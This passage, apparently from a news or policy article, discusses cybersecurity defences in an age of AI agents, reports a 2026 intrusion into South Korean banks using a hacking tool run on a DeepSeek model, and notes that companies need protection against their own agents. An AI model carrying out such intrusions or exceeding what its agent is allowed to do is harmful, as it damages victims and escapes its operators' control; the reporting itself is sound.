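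In cybersecurity, the equivalent is to repair software, limit what each account can do and watch networks for intruders. These defences are already needed. According to the House chairs, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, using an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical AI policy research at Hugging Face, argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent is allowed to do. These measures protect a company against its own agents as well as other people's, but they can't control what an attacker's agent does on the attacker's computer.
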